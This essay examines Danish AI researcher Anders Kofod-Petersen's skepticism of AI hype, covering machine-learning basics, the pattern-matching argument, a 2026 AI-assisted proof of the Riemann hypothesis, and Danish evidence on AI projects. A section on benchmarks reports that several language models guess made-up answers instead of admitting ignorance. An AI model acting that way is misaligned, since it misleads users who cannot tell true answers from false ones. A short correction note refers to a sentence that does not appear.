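# Anders Kofod-Petersen's skepticism toward AI hype in Danish public debate

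## Who Kofod-Petersen is and where he has stated his views

Anders Kofod-Petersen is a Danish computer scientist who builds artificial intelligence (AI) for companies and teaches it as a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. From at least 2017 to 2020 he was also deputy director of the Alexandra Institute, a Danish company that helps businesses use computer science research. He has argued publicly that buyers of AI often don't know what they are getting, and that people hold machines to a standard that humans fail to meet. Both arguments bear on AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence. The word "skeptic" fits him a little oddly, because he has worked in the field for more than two decades, plainly enjoys it, and makes his living from it.

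### Career

In an interview from about 2020, Response-ability.tech's *Anders Kofod-Petersen*, he recalled that he tried to become a chef before turning to AI. When that failed, he looked for a way to make science fiction without having to write it. AI let him build clever things and study intelligence at the same time. His staff profile, NTNU's *Anders Kofod-Petersen*, lists a 2002 master's thesis on robots that adapt through genetic programming, a method in which a computer develops programs by varying them and keeping the better ones.

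Kofod-Petersen received his doctorate in 2007, also at NTNU. His subject was ambient intelligence, or computing built into the surroundings and meant to notice what people are doing and help them without waiting for a command. He approached it through case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar past case and adapting its solution. In 2009 he and Agnar Aamodt, a frequent co-author, published an evaluation of the approach on a hospital ward. Other papers applied case-based reasoning to traffic at urban intersections and, in 2011, to assembling armies for the tabletop game Warhammer.

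Much of this work concerned explanation. From 2007 he and Jörg Cassens wrote several papers on "explanation-aware" systems, which can explain their behavior to users. In 2010 he, Helge Langseth and Aamodt used case-based reasoning to explain the output of Bayesian networks, models that link uncertain events by probabilities. The output of such a network may be an 80 percent chance of some event, with no reason that a nurse or driver could check. Kofod-Petersen (2024) still listed explanation-aware systems first among his research fields in *Kunstig intelligens*, a set of Danish lecture slides.

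Some of his older paper titles already sound wary. In 2013 he co-wrote "Ambient Assistive Technology Considered Harmful" and a study titled "Proceed with Caution", about replacing paper pain maps (body drawings on which patients mark where it hurts) with computerized ones. "Considered harmful" is a running joke in computer science titles, so the first title is weak evidence of wariness.

By 2017 Kofod-Petersen was at the Alexandra Institute and kept an adjunct professorship at NTNU. NeIC, a Nordic organisation for research computing, described the institute that year as a non-profit company that turns invention into innovation. He called it a private company with "a rubber stamp" from the research ministry, whose job is to get university research into firms, mostly Danish ones, as fast as possible while earning enough to pay its staff. The institute does not specialise in any one industry,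 and he mentioned drones, art installations that visitors can chat with, and models that predict which customers a financial firm is about to lose. By his estimate, about four fifths of the staff had a background in the natural sciences. The others included anthropologists and people trained in economics, whom he wanted because somebody had to understand the people who would use the systems.

According to *Dr Anders Kofod-Petersen*, Response-ability.tech's speaker biography for a 2020 conference, he managed the institute's Data Science and Engineering Lab and led DABAI, the Danish Center for Big Data Analytics Innovation. DABAI was a partnership of companies and public bodies with a budget of 117 million Danish kroner, including 45 million from Innovation Fund Denmark. So he has run a large, partly public data project and has also criticized how the public sector buys its IT.

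His main job now is at PiedBoeuf, a company he founded and owns, where he works on putting AI into industry. In February 2024 he presented himself as chief executive of both PiedBoeuf and a second firm of his, OptikosPrime. He is still a professor at NTNU, where the one course on his profile is called "Saving the planet whilst making money with Artificial Intelligence".

Kofod-Petersen sells AI himself, yet he told an interviewer in 2020 that people who purchase it are buying "smoke and mirrors". There is little evidence on whether this criticism serves as marketing. It could attract customers who have learned to distrust other suppliers, but a seller usually earns more from customers who expect too much than from customers who ask for tests. He has also been frank about the trade. He used to run a consultancy, and he joked that his favourite business model for one was to build something,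 send a bill, and send another when it stopped working. He said that at Alexandra, where he was deputy director, a project had succeeded if the customer never called back, though the institute also had services of its own to sell.

*Correction: in the paragraph above, the sentence beginning "I doubt" is garbled. It should read: "The incentive also runs the other way: a seller usually earns more from customers who expect too much than from customers who ask for tests."*

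### Machine learning, language models and case-based reasoning

Machine learning means fitting a function to examples so that it gives useful outputs for new inputs. On his slides Kofod-Petersen put it almost that way: there is a function that maps input data to a pattern, and we just have to find it. Suppose the examples are $n$ flats, each with a description $x_i$ (size, age, district) and a price $y_i$. A programmer picks a family of functions $f_\theta$, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, and a computer adjusts those numbers to make the average error

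$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

as small as it can, where $L$ measures how far each guess lies from the true price. The real test comes afterwards, on flats that played no part in the fitting, because a function can reproduce every price in the sample and still be useless for the next flat on the market. Guessing a number in this way is regression. Guessing a category, such as "will sell within a month", is classification, and many problems fit either mould.

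A language model is roughly a classifier with very many categories. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece, a word or part of a word, from what came before. After "The capital of Denmark is", a good model gives "Copenhagen" a high probability. To produce a whole answer, the computer picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks, so its final behaviour depends on more than the statistics of the original text. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such models.

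Case-based reasoning works differently, because the examples stay in use. The slides give its four steps as retrieve, reuse, revise and retain, and propose it for public casework. Imagine a municipality with a new application for home help. The program retrieves the most similar earlier application and reuses that decision, with changes where the two applicants differ. Somebody then tests the result and revises it if it fails, and the program retains the new case if there is something to learn from it. Retrieval needs a measure of likeness, often a weighted sum:

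$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\sum_j w_j\, s_j(q_j,c_j)$$

Here $s_j$ scores how alike the new case $q$ and the old case $c$ are on feature $j$, and $w_j$ sets how much that feature counts. If the weights make the postcode count for more than the applicant's health, the program will retrieve the wrong precedent.

Kofod-Petersen specialises in "knowledge-intensive" case-based reasoning, which adds an explicit model of the subject to the store of cases. This appeals to people interested in explanation because the program can show the precedent it used, and a caseworker can then dispute whether it fits. If the old decision was bad, the new one may well be too. A language model can also write out a reason, but nothing guarantees that the reason matches the calculation behind the answer. In 2019 he and Sondre Hegdal combined the two approaches, publishing a hybrid of case-based reasoning and an artificial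 neural network, the type of adjustable function behind today's language models.

### Public statements, 2015 to 2024

The earliest item with an obvious bearing on hype is "Roboter kan ikke alt" ("Robots can't do everything"), a 2015 commentary he wrote for NRK Ytring, the opinion section of Norway's public broadcaster. NTNU lists only its title, year and outlet, which isn't enough to reconstruct his argument. Few people would disagree with the title, and it leaves open which tasks he had in mind and whether he thought robots would learn them later.

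Three years later, he contributed to Microsoft's *Kunstig intelligens i Danmark*, a report on the potential of AI in Denmark and the barriers to it. Microsoft Denmark published it in April 2018 with LEAD Agency, a communications firm, after interviews with 23 politicians, researchers and business people. Its headline percentages describe those 23 people rather than a larger survey sample. The 87 percent who expected AI to have a positive or very positive effect on Danish society were 20 interviewees.

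The report also contains a small example of hype. In the foreword, Microsoft Denmark's chief executive, Marianne Dahl Steensen, said the brewer Carlsberg was already using AI to "taste" beer and find new flavours. But according to the case study later in the report, Carlsberg's researchers and their partners still had to validate the technology and make it usable.

Microsoft quotes Kofod-Petersen only twice, first on schooling. He said the most important thing was to have capable people, and not only in technical subjects. He gave the example of a child starting first grade, and asked what we teach that child and whether we have adapted the whole course of education to a new kind of learning. His answer was no, not yet. He was criticizing Denmark's preparation for AI, and took for granted that AI would matter. He was still making the case in 2024, when he called in his slides for bringing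 AI into schools.

The second quotation comes from a discussion of who bears responsibility when, for example, a driverless car has to choose between harming its passengers and harming someone on the road. "A system must be able to rationalise its own behaviour," he said (in Danish), and he named transparency and information as the key. "Rationalise" can mean giving the reasons that actually produced a decision or finding a respectable reason afterwards, and only the first helps a person who wants to know where a decision went wrong. His stress on transparency suggests that he meant the first. By 2024 his demand had become softer, or at least more practical. He wanted people choosing a tool to ask first, among other questions, whether their problem needs rationalisation.

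The report's passage headed "Skru ned for hypen" ("Turn down the hype") quotes Hanne Shapiro, who runs her own firm, Hanne Shapiro Futures, rather than Kofod-Petersen. She said that almost every week she met seminar audiences who believed that the technology was much further along than it was, and that AI was something one simply plugs in. They did not grasp how much training it takes or how good the data must be. Janus Sandsgaard of the business organisation Dansk Erhverv called AI a dustbin term into which people throw everything. He added that a machine trained on building permits becomes good at building permits, and that nobody would then hand it cases about taking children into care. Lars Frelle-Petersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry thought that the debate sometimes made the use of AI sound more advanced than it was. Warnings about hype were common enough in Denmark in 2018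 that Microsoft printed several from people other than Kofod-Petersen.

He speaks at greatest length in an interview he gave in English in about 2020 for the podcast series of the Response-ability.tech conference. It covers buying AI, responsibility for its use and the case for putting it in courtrooms. The questions are friendly, and the interviewer never presses him for evidence. His talk at the conference was titled "Ethics, bias, fairness and what's wrong with (artificial) intelligence?", and the brackets are a fair clue to his attitude. The summary on Response-ability.tech introduces AI more favorably than most skeptics would, describing it as "in a pretty good shape" in its 65th year and finally out of the laboratory.

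He showed the Danish slides, dated 4 February 2024, at a meeting of LOF, an adult education association. Their title translates as "Artificial intelligence: what, when, why and a little how". They cover choosing suitable problems for AI, ethics and regulation, and what ordinary citizens need to know. Several slides have little text beyond a heading, so most of his spoken argument is missing. The text does not mention language models, although ChatGPT had been released fourteen months earlier. He may well have talked about them, but the interview and the Microsoft report both predate ChatGPT, which leaves very little from him on the systems that most people now mean by AI.

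Searches for his name found no Danish press article that quotes him, though they did not cover every outlet separately. An account of his views therefore has to rely on the Microsoft report, the 2020 interview and talk summary, the 2024 slides and NTNU's profile. He does not say in any of these that AI is unintelligent because it only matches statistical patterns. His definition of an intelligent act, on one of the 2024 slides, begins with observing a pattern.

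## Patterns, understanding and intelligence

Whether finding patterns can amount to intelligence depends a good deal on what counts as a pattern. On his 2024 slides, Kofod-Petersen used "pattern" to mean whatever a function returns when a computer feeds it data, which can be something as ordinary as a price.

### Guessing numbers, classes and words

Regression, or guessing a number, usually starts from a table. Suppose three flats of 40, 60 and 80 square metres sold for 2.1, 2.9 and 4.0 million kroner, and a programmer decides to look for a straight line. The line with the smallest average squared error is

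$$\text{price} = 0.15 + 0.0475 \times \text{size}$$

in millions of kroner. It gives 2.05, 3.00 and 3.95, so its average squared error is 0.005. The simpler line $0.05 \times \text{size}$ looks just as good to the eye, but its error is 0.0067 and it loses. For a flat of 70 square metres that was not in the table, the winning line gives 3.475 million. All the "learning" here consists of finding 0.15 and 0.0475. The same line also prices a flat of zero square metres at 150,000 kroner, so it's wise to trust a fitted pattern only near the examples it came from.

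For classification, or guessing a class, take a bank that wants to know which customers are about to leave, and suppose it looks only at $x$, the number of times a customer logged in last month. A simple function for the probability of leaving is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-0.5x)}}$$

The function gives a customer with two logins a 73 percent chance of leaving and a customer with eight logins a 12 percent chance. If the bank flags everybody above 50 percent, it flags those with fewer than four logins. The computer finds the 2 and the 0.5 by minimising the error, measured as $-\ln$ of the probability the function gave to what happened. For the two-login customer, the error is 0.31 if the customer left and 1.31 if the customer stayed.

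For a language model, the classes are the pieces of text in its vocabulary. The function gives each candidate $k$ a score $z_k$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the", and the only candidates are "stove" with a score of 3, "table" with 1 and "moon" with −2. Their probabilities are 87.6, 11.8 and 0.6 percent. If the original text continued with "table", the penalty is 2.13, and training nudges the model's adjustable numbers so that "table" would have scored a little higher.

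Calling this classification describes the form of the output but very little of the calculation behind it. The text "The sum of 4,718 and 2,695 is", for example, should continue with 7,413. That sum may appear nowhere in the training text, so counting which words tend to follow which others won't help. A function that keeps getting such sums right must be doing something equivalent to addition.

### His definition of an intelligent act

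On the slide where he introduced machine learning, Kofod-Petersen described an intelligent act as observing a pattern, which lets us predict a pattern, so that we can make a decision and act sensibly. In the bank example, observing means collecting the logins, and predicting means estimating a 73 percent chance that the customer will leave. Suppose the customer earns the bank 4,000 kroner a year and a discount of 1,000 would certainly keep them. The discount is then worth offering whenever the chance of leaving is above 25 percent, so the bank decides to offer it and acts by phoning the customer. The fitted function did only the observing and predicting, and someone had to settle what the bank wanted before it could make a decision.

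The word "us" may mean that a person and a machine perform the intelligent act together, which would suit his view of AI as a toolbox, or it may just be a way of addressing an evening class. Either way, the definition is broad. A spam filter observes features of an email, predicts that it is junk, decides, and moves it to another folder. Only the word "sensibly" could exclude the filter, and the slide doesn't define it. The slide also doesn't mention understanding, though it would be unfair to treat a teaching slide as a worked-out theory of mind.

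He even suggested that people are weak at the first step. Another slide describes humans as super good at constructing patterns and not especially good at recognising them, presumably meaning that we see patterns that aren't there. He probably didn't consider pattern-finding beneath intelligence, since he listed being bad at it as a human failing.

Kofod-Petersen sounds more like a standard skeptic in two remarks from his 2020 interview with Response-ability.tech. One came when he was asked for a success story and chose language processing. He said modern methods generally beat humans on most standard tests, "as long as it does not involve too much proper understanding". The rest of his answer was positive and described an open-source collection of Danish language tools, which the Alexandra Institute ran so that companies would not each have to build the same thing. His brief qualification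 implies that some language tasks require proper understanding and that the systems of 2020 did not have enough of it, though he didn't specify how much would be too much for them.

The other remark, "It doesn't know anything!", is blunter. Kofod-Petersen made it when asked how he would define responsible AI, while explaining why a machine cannot be responsible. In that context, it means that AI doesn't know right from wrong. Quoted without the question, the remark would read as a claim about AI's capabilities, which he was not making.

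### The pattern-matching claim

The pattern-matching claim is the claim that current AI only finds statistical regularities and is therefore not intelligent. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Current AI systems find patterns in data, and do nothing else.
2. Finding patterns, however well, is not understanding.
3. Intelligence requires understanding.
4. So current AI systems are not intelligent.

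The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Kofod-Petersen states most of the first premise when he describes machine learning as the search for a function from data to a pattern, but he calls this its "simplest form" and never adds "nothing else". He comes close to the second in 2020, when he contrasts doing well on tests with proper understanding. But distinguishing tasks that need a lot of understanding from tasks that need little is a weaker claim than saying that no amount of pattern-finding could ever count as understanding. He never states the third premise, and his own definition of an intelligent act does not depend on it. He does not draw the conclusion either.

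One could repair his argument by adding that nobody can act *sensibly* without understanding the situation. That would restore the third premise, but it would need a defence, because the spam filter usually acts sensibly enough without such understanding.

A deeper problem is that "pattern" changes meaning between the first two premises. If a pattern is a surface regularity, such as "kettle" often appearing near "stove", the second premise is very plausible, but the first is false of any system that can add numbers it has never seen together. The first premise is almost true by definition if a pattern is any regularity that a function can capture. But patterns then include arithmetic, grammar and the rules of logic, and it is no longer obvious that a system that has mastered all of these understands nothing. A skeptic who wants to keep both premises has to say which patterns are too shallow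 to count, and then check whether current systems are limited to them.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

One good test is a problem whose answer nobody had written down, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a smooth formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. In one of its equivalent forms, the hypothesis is that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, called the hypothesis a question of "optimal control on the count of prime numbers" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

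Alpöge proved it with Claude and released the proof on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step of an argument. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

When an AI company's employee announces a triumph for the company's product, readers have reason to suspect hype. In this case they don't have to take Anthropic's word, because the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were both correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted its wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same raw proof. Two independent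 tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the one in Mathlib and not an easier variant. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. For two of these checkers, there is a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that pattern-finding systems can never do much. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training text, because no one had found one in 167 years. A skeptic can fairly reply that Alpöge is an expert and took part, so the result is the joint work of a person and a machine. A skeptic can also fairly say that mathematics in Lean suits a system that makes mistakes unusually well, since the checker rejects every bad step and the system can try again. But blind trial and error would never get through 17 million lines, so the system's guesses have to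 be good.

Whether Claude *understood* the proof is a separate question, and mathematicians were themselves struggling to follow it a week after the release, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge had published no paper explaining it in ordinary language. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that the number was a joke (Landymore puts the real length at 60,000). He also bet that most of the material was unnecessary. The Lean and Mathlib communities were certain that the theorem was true, but they were still looking forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

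"Understanding" can mean at least three things here. It can mean correctly applying what one knows to a new case, and a new proof is strong evidence of that, at least within mathematics. It can mean being able to explain why something is true in a way that helps with the next problem, and a correct proof that people cannot read is much weaker evidence of that. It can also mean the conscious experience of seeing the point, and a proof is not evidence for or against that. The second premise of the pattern-matching claim is hardest to refute under the last meaning, because no test result could count against it, but for the same reason it cannot help predict which tasks a system will fail.

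Kofod-Petersen did give such a warning in a 2020 aside, when he said he expected machines to do well except where a test called for too much proper understanding. If proving the Riemann hypothesis requires that understanding, current systems have passed the limit he set. If even that proof doesn't require it, his exception covers much less than most listeners in 2020 would have supposed. His remark was reasonable for the language software of the time, but it would be a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

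### How often models guess

Few answers to everyday questions can be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. A person who asks a language model for the year of a treaty or the dose of a drug has to rely on the model to know the answer or admit that it doesn't. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test that measures both, using factual questions on a range of economically relevant topics. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, reports the share of questions a model gets right and its "hallucination rate", the tendency to guess when it does not know the answer.

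In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 58 percent correct and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. People easily misread the second figure, which applies only to the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, it answered 58 correctly, gave wrong answers to about five of the other 42, and mostly declined to answer the rest. A model with the same knowledge but a hallucination rate of 59 percent would give about 25 wrong answers. The user would see 83 answers, nearly a third of them false, and might have no way to tell which.

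That higher rate is real. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, the rate was 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All these figures come from a version of the test that Artificial Analysis (2026) had just updated to remove questions that were public or had become too easy, so they should not be compared with older figures.

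The figures partly fit the pattern-matching claim. Training a function to continue text rewards plausible continuations, and a made-up date is often more plausible than a statement that the answer is unknown. But if this explained everything, all language models should guess at similar rates, and their rates range from 4 to 59 percent. This spread suggests that much depends on how a developer trains and sets up a particular model. More knowledge doesn't prevent guessing either. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers of any model, and Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon (58 against 48 percent) but guessed more readily.

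So "it doesn't know anything" is false by any ordinary standard of knowing facts if it is read as a claim about capability, which Kofod-Petersen did not intend. But several leading models are bad at recognising where their knowledge stops. This is a serious defect in a tool for looking things up, and a person choosing a tool should care about it more than about the word "intelligent". *AA-Omniscience* similarly concludes that, where knowledge matters, people should choose a model for the particular use and not for its general performance.

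### What researchers mean by "intelligence"

Kofod-Petersen's definition is one professor's, so it is useful to know how common it is. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers' views on intelligence, run by four researchers at two Copenhagen universities between November 2024 and January 2025. They condensed 72 published definitions into ten criteria, each with a short explanation, and added three more (language understanding, creativity and consciousness) that respondents could interpret for themselves. They sent the survey through mailing lists and social media and got 303 complete responses from fields including language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and linguistics. Another 86 people started but did not finish, many of them stopping when the questions moved from their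 background to intelligence.

Respondents ticked the criteria that belonged to their idea of intelligence and, separately, those that systems based on language models lacked. These are some of the results:

| Criterion | Part of intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
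| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Perception and goal achievement roughly match the first and last steps of Kofod-Petersen's intelligent act, and his middle steps resemble planning, which the survey explained as anticipating events and organising actions. The respondents' top three are at most implicit in his account. A function that predicts well for new flats does generalize, but most researchers wanted the ability to handle a new *kind* of situation, which is harder.

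Only 29 percent agreed that current systems were intelligent, while about 40 percent said so of future systems built on similar technology. Students were the most willing to call the systems intelligent, at 56 percent. Among senior researchers, 77 percent disagreed, as did 73 percent of those who gave AI as their field and 86 percent of computational linguists. When respondents were asked which of a range of creatures and machines were intelligent, language models ranked between ants and amoebas.

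On this evidence, a Danish professor who declined to call ChatGPT intelligent in early 2025 would have been in the mainstream. But the pattern-matching claim does not seem to be the main reason respondents refused to call the systems intelligent. Højer and colleagues were surprised that only about a third of respondents said the systems lacked understanding, given how many papers in the field treat reliance on surface patterns as evidence against it. Since 71 percent refused to call the systems intelligent, at least about half of those who refused did not list understanding as missing. They were more concerned about reasoning, planning and adaptability, which can be tested.

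The sample has obvious weaknesses. The respondents were self-selected, most worked at universities, and most worked in north-western Europe or North America. Some objected to a yes-or-no question about something that comes in degrees. The 16 percent of respondents whose goal was to build intelligent technology were more likely to say that it already existed, which could reflect insight or wishful thinking.

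The survey's age matters more than any of this. The last answers came in nearly two years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The criterion that most respondents found lacking was reasoning, which the survey explained as "logical inference", and the proof consists almost entirely of that. Adaptability is harder to judge, because proving one theorem is weak evidence of how the same system would handle a complaint to a Danish municipality.

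## How AI is oversold and badly bought

Town halls and companies need to judge how well an AI system will work in their own offices before they buy it, and Kofod-Petersen thinks most can't. He made his "smoke and mirrors" remark to Response-ability.tech after complaining about a "huge issue in competence" among people purchasing the technology. He didn't put all the blame on buyers, saying that AI is hard to get into and that there are too few specialists to build it properly.

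His "smoke and mirrors" complaint is about overselling, and it is compatible with his earlier praise for AI. Three years before, when the Alexandra Institute was opening a centre in Copenhagen to help small businesses and public bodies use AI, CPH Post's *Denmark emerging as a serious player in the game of AI* (2017) quoted him as saying that AI "is not invisible hocus-pocus, but a new, wonderful toolbox". He was promoting the centre, so some cheerfulness was to be expected. Sellers can oversell even an excellent product by promising more than the buyer will get. That is different from selling a weak technology, one that even careful buyers can't get useful work out of.

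### Buying a colleague

His first piece of advice is to treat an AI project as a change to the organisation. He said an ordinary computer waits for someone to press a key, whereas newer systems may ask the employee to do something, which makes them more like a new colleague. He said customers who insist on running such a project as an IT purchase should give him half the money, keep the other half and do nothing, because both sides would be better off and nobody would have a disaster to clean up.

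A mail-sorting system in Norddjurs, a municipality in eastern Jutland, illustrates his point. The system achieved a distribution rate of 80 percent, according to *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter* (2024), an evaluation for Denmark's digitalisation agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) and the associations of municipalities and regions. At that rate, 200 of every 1,000 letters still need a person. Somebody also has to decide who takes those, who checks the other 800, and what the people who used to sort the mail will do now, because the software can't settle these questions.

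His other advice is to use the scientific method. Buyers should ask what they are trying to do, whether they know what it requires, and how they will test the result and its robustness. For the mail system, the aim might be to get each letter to the right caseworker a day sooner. That requires old letters labelled with the correct department. A fair test uses letters the system hasn't seen, and a robustness test adds crooked scans, bad spelling and letters about two things at once. A buyer who can't describe such a test can easily be misled by a good sales demonstration.

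He thought Danish public purchasing worked against this kind of testing. He said an authority spends two years writing requirements that are obsolete by the time it finishes, then another two building a system that also becomes obsolete.

### Model drift

A system can also pass every test and go wrong later. Kofod-Petersen doubted that companies could tell when their models or the world were drifting. The bank function described earlier flags customers with fewer than four logins a month as likely to leave. Suppose the bank launches a phone app and everybody starts logging in twice as often. A dissatisfied customer who used to log in three times a month now logs in six times, so their estimated chance of leaving falls from 62 to 27 percent. The bank no longer phones them, though they are just as dissatisfied. The function is the same, but its estimates are now wrong because the relation between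 logins and leaving has changed.

The bank can catch this by comparing predictions with what happens. If the probabilities for a month add up to 80 departures and 140 customers leave, the bank should investigate and probably refit the function on newer data. That takes staff and money after the project has officially ended. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen tells authorities to budget for retraining and monitoring, and lists changes to the model and its terms among the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text or images). *Typiske faldgruber i AI-projekter og hvordan I undgår dem* (Bourbeau, 2025), a set of slides on common pitfalls from Kofod-Petersen's former employer, the Alexandra Institute, warns that even small changes in data can affect a model drastically.

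### Half-empty lorries

In his 2024 slides, Kofod-Petersen still called AI a toolbox and told his audience to choose both the problem and the tool carefully. His rule for choosing a problem was to find one that people are not very good at. His examples included municipal casework and freight.

The tool he proposed for freight was the vehicle routing problem, a family of mathematical puzzles about sending vehicles from a depot to a set of customers as cheaply as possible. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of driving from place $i$ to place $j$, and let $x_{ijk}$ be 1 if vehicle $k$ makes that trip and 0 if it doesn't. The planner wants to minimise

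$$\sum_k \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ijk}$$

under the conditions that exactly one vehicle visits each customer, no vehicle carries more than it can hold, and every route starts and ends at the depot.

Even with one lorry, the number of possible routes quickly becomes too large to check. Ten stops can be visited in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders, because there are 10 choices for the first stop, 9 for the second and so on. Twenty stops allow about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years. The common-sense rule of always driving to the nearest remaining stop can also give a needlessly long route. If a straight road has stops 4 and 14 kilometres east of the depot and 5 kilometres west of it, a driver who follows this rule covers 46 kilometres, including the return to the depot, while one who finishes the eastern side first covers 38. Good algorithms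 find short routes without checking every order, and they don't need machine learning.

So routing suits his rule well, but his evidence that people are bad at it is shakier. The slide puts the share of lorries driving empty at about 50 percent. Eurostat's 2020 figures, reported in trans.info's *Eurostata data shows 1 in 5 EU road transportations were empty runs*, put empty running at about a fifth of the kilometres driven in the EU, and at only 8 percent for Denmark. He may have been counting journeys instead of kilometres, but loaded journeys in the EU would then have to be four times as long as empty ones on average. He may also have meant partly empty lorries, which are a different problem.

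Not every empty lorry is a planning mistake, either. The highest share was in Cyprus, at 44 percent, which Eurostat's analysts attribute to goods flowing one way, from the ports and to building sites. An algorithm can't fill a lorry when there is nothing to bring back. Where return loads do exist, finding them requires solving the pickup-and-delivery version of the problem, which is also on his list, rather than just improving the order of stops.

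The business case can still hold even though the figure is wrong, because, according to the slide, hauliers' margins are only −4 to 2 percent. For a haulier with 100 million kroner in revenue and 98 million in costs, cutting costs by 2 percent would nearly double the 2 million profit.

### The warning from the IT University

Other Danish researchers were harsher about the market. In September 2017, about five weeks before the Copenhagen centre opened, Gandrup (2017), in *Digitalisering*, interviewed Philippe Bonnet and Rune Møller Jensen of the IT University of Copenhagen, who considered AI overhyped and the hype dangerous. Jensen described a great swindle in which the clever trick the less clever into bad investments, and said managers were being intimidated into decisions with little basis. Bonnet wanted companies to map their work processes in full detail first, which he said was hard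 for the company and impossible for an outside consultant. Kofod-Petersen's institute offered companies roughly that kind of help, so he presumably disagreed on the last point.

Jensen also came much closer than Kofod-Petersen to the pattern-matching claim. He said that AI mostly meant machines that recognise patterns "at a perceptual level", far from social intelligence and decision-making. That was a fair description of much of the AI of 2017, but it fits systems that prove theorems poorly. He expected AI to replace only parts of most jobs, and named sales among the work that would resist replacement. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised experiments at an online retailer in which generative AI raised sales in most of the uses tested, by up to 16.3 percent, and had no detectable effect in others. Those uses are still only part of a sales job, so the results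 weaken Jensen's forecast but don't refute it. The advice to study the work before buying has held up better than his account of the technology.

### Whether the projects pay off

The best Danish evidence on public AI projects is the evaluation that includes the Norddjurs mail system. It covered 40 projects, half in municipalities and half in the regions, which run the hospitals. By spring 2024, 18 projects were still under way and 22 had finished. Only six of the finished projects, about one in four, were in operation, and the other 16 had ended without coming into use. All six in operation had produced financial gains, as had three of those still under way.

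The 16 failures are weak evidence that sellers overpromise, because most of the authorities developed their own systems and some of the failures had little to do with what the software could do. Køge municipality had a model that predicted which home-care recipients would go into hospital within 30 days. It caught about half of the admissions, and about 80 percent of its warnings were right. The municipality dropped it because nobody could find a clear enough legal basis for profiling citizens in this way. Across all the projects, 79 percent had trouble with data, 68 percent with the law and 53 percent with organisation.

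One of the successes, FleetOptimiser, would fit in Kofod-Petersen's slides because the problem was dull and the result easy to count. The tool, developed in a project led by Syddjurs municipality, simulates trips that staff have already driven and works out how many cars and bicycles each site needs. Aarhus tried it on home care, found 13 cars too many and cut the fleet by 30 percent, which is estimated to save 3 million kroner over five years. The evaluation advises managers to choose projects by need, not by how exciting they are.

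Chatbots are harder to judge because people use them for many different tasks. Mads Bjørn-Møldrup of PA Consulting predicted that generative AI would reach every part of Danish organisations in 2025. In *I predicted layoffs and shockwaves* (Bjørn-Møldrup, 2025), he admitted that he was wrong, though he blamed people more than the technology. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. They found average time savings of 3 percent, or 67 minutes in a 37-hour week, and no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. A later summary of the paper rules out effects above 2 percent after two years, even at workplaces that had invested substantially.

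That weakens the case of anyone who sold chatbots as a revolution. It doesn't show that employers wasted their money, because a worker who saves an hour and spends it on something else useful will have the same pay and hours as before. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that workers reported productivity benefits and that new AI-related tasks were widespread.

Studies from other countries find modest, uneven gains. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists research on EU and American firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent, mostly in large firms. That is bad news for the small businesses that the Copenhagen centre was meant to help. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), large American companies in the early stages of adoption were 1 to 3 percent less profitable than those without AI, while companies that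 had built it deeply into their work were about 6 percent more profitable. Profitable companies may find deep adoption easier to afford, and revenue per employee showed no link with AI. Still, a dip followed by a gain would make sense if the hard part is reorganising the work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also gives slow organisational change as a likely reason why effects are smaller in the wider economy than in experiments.

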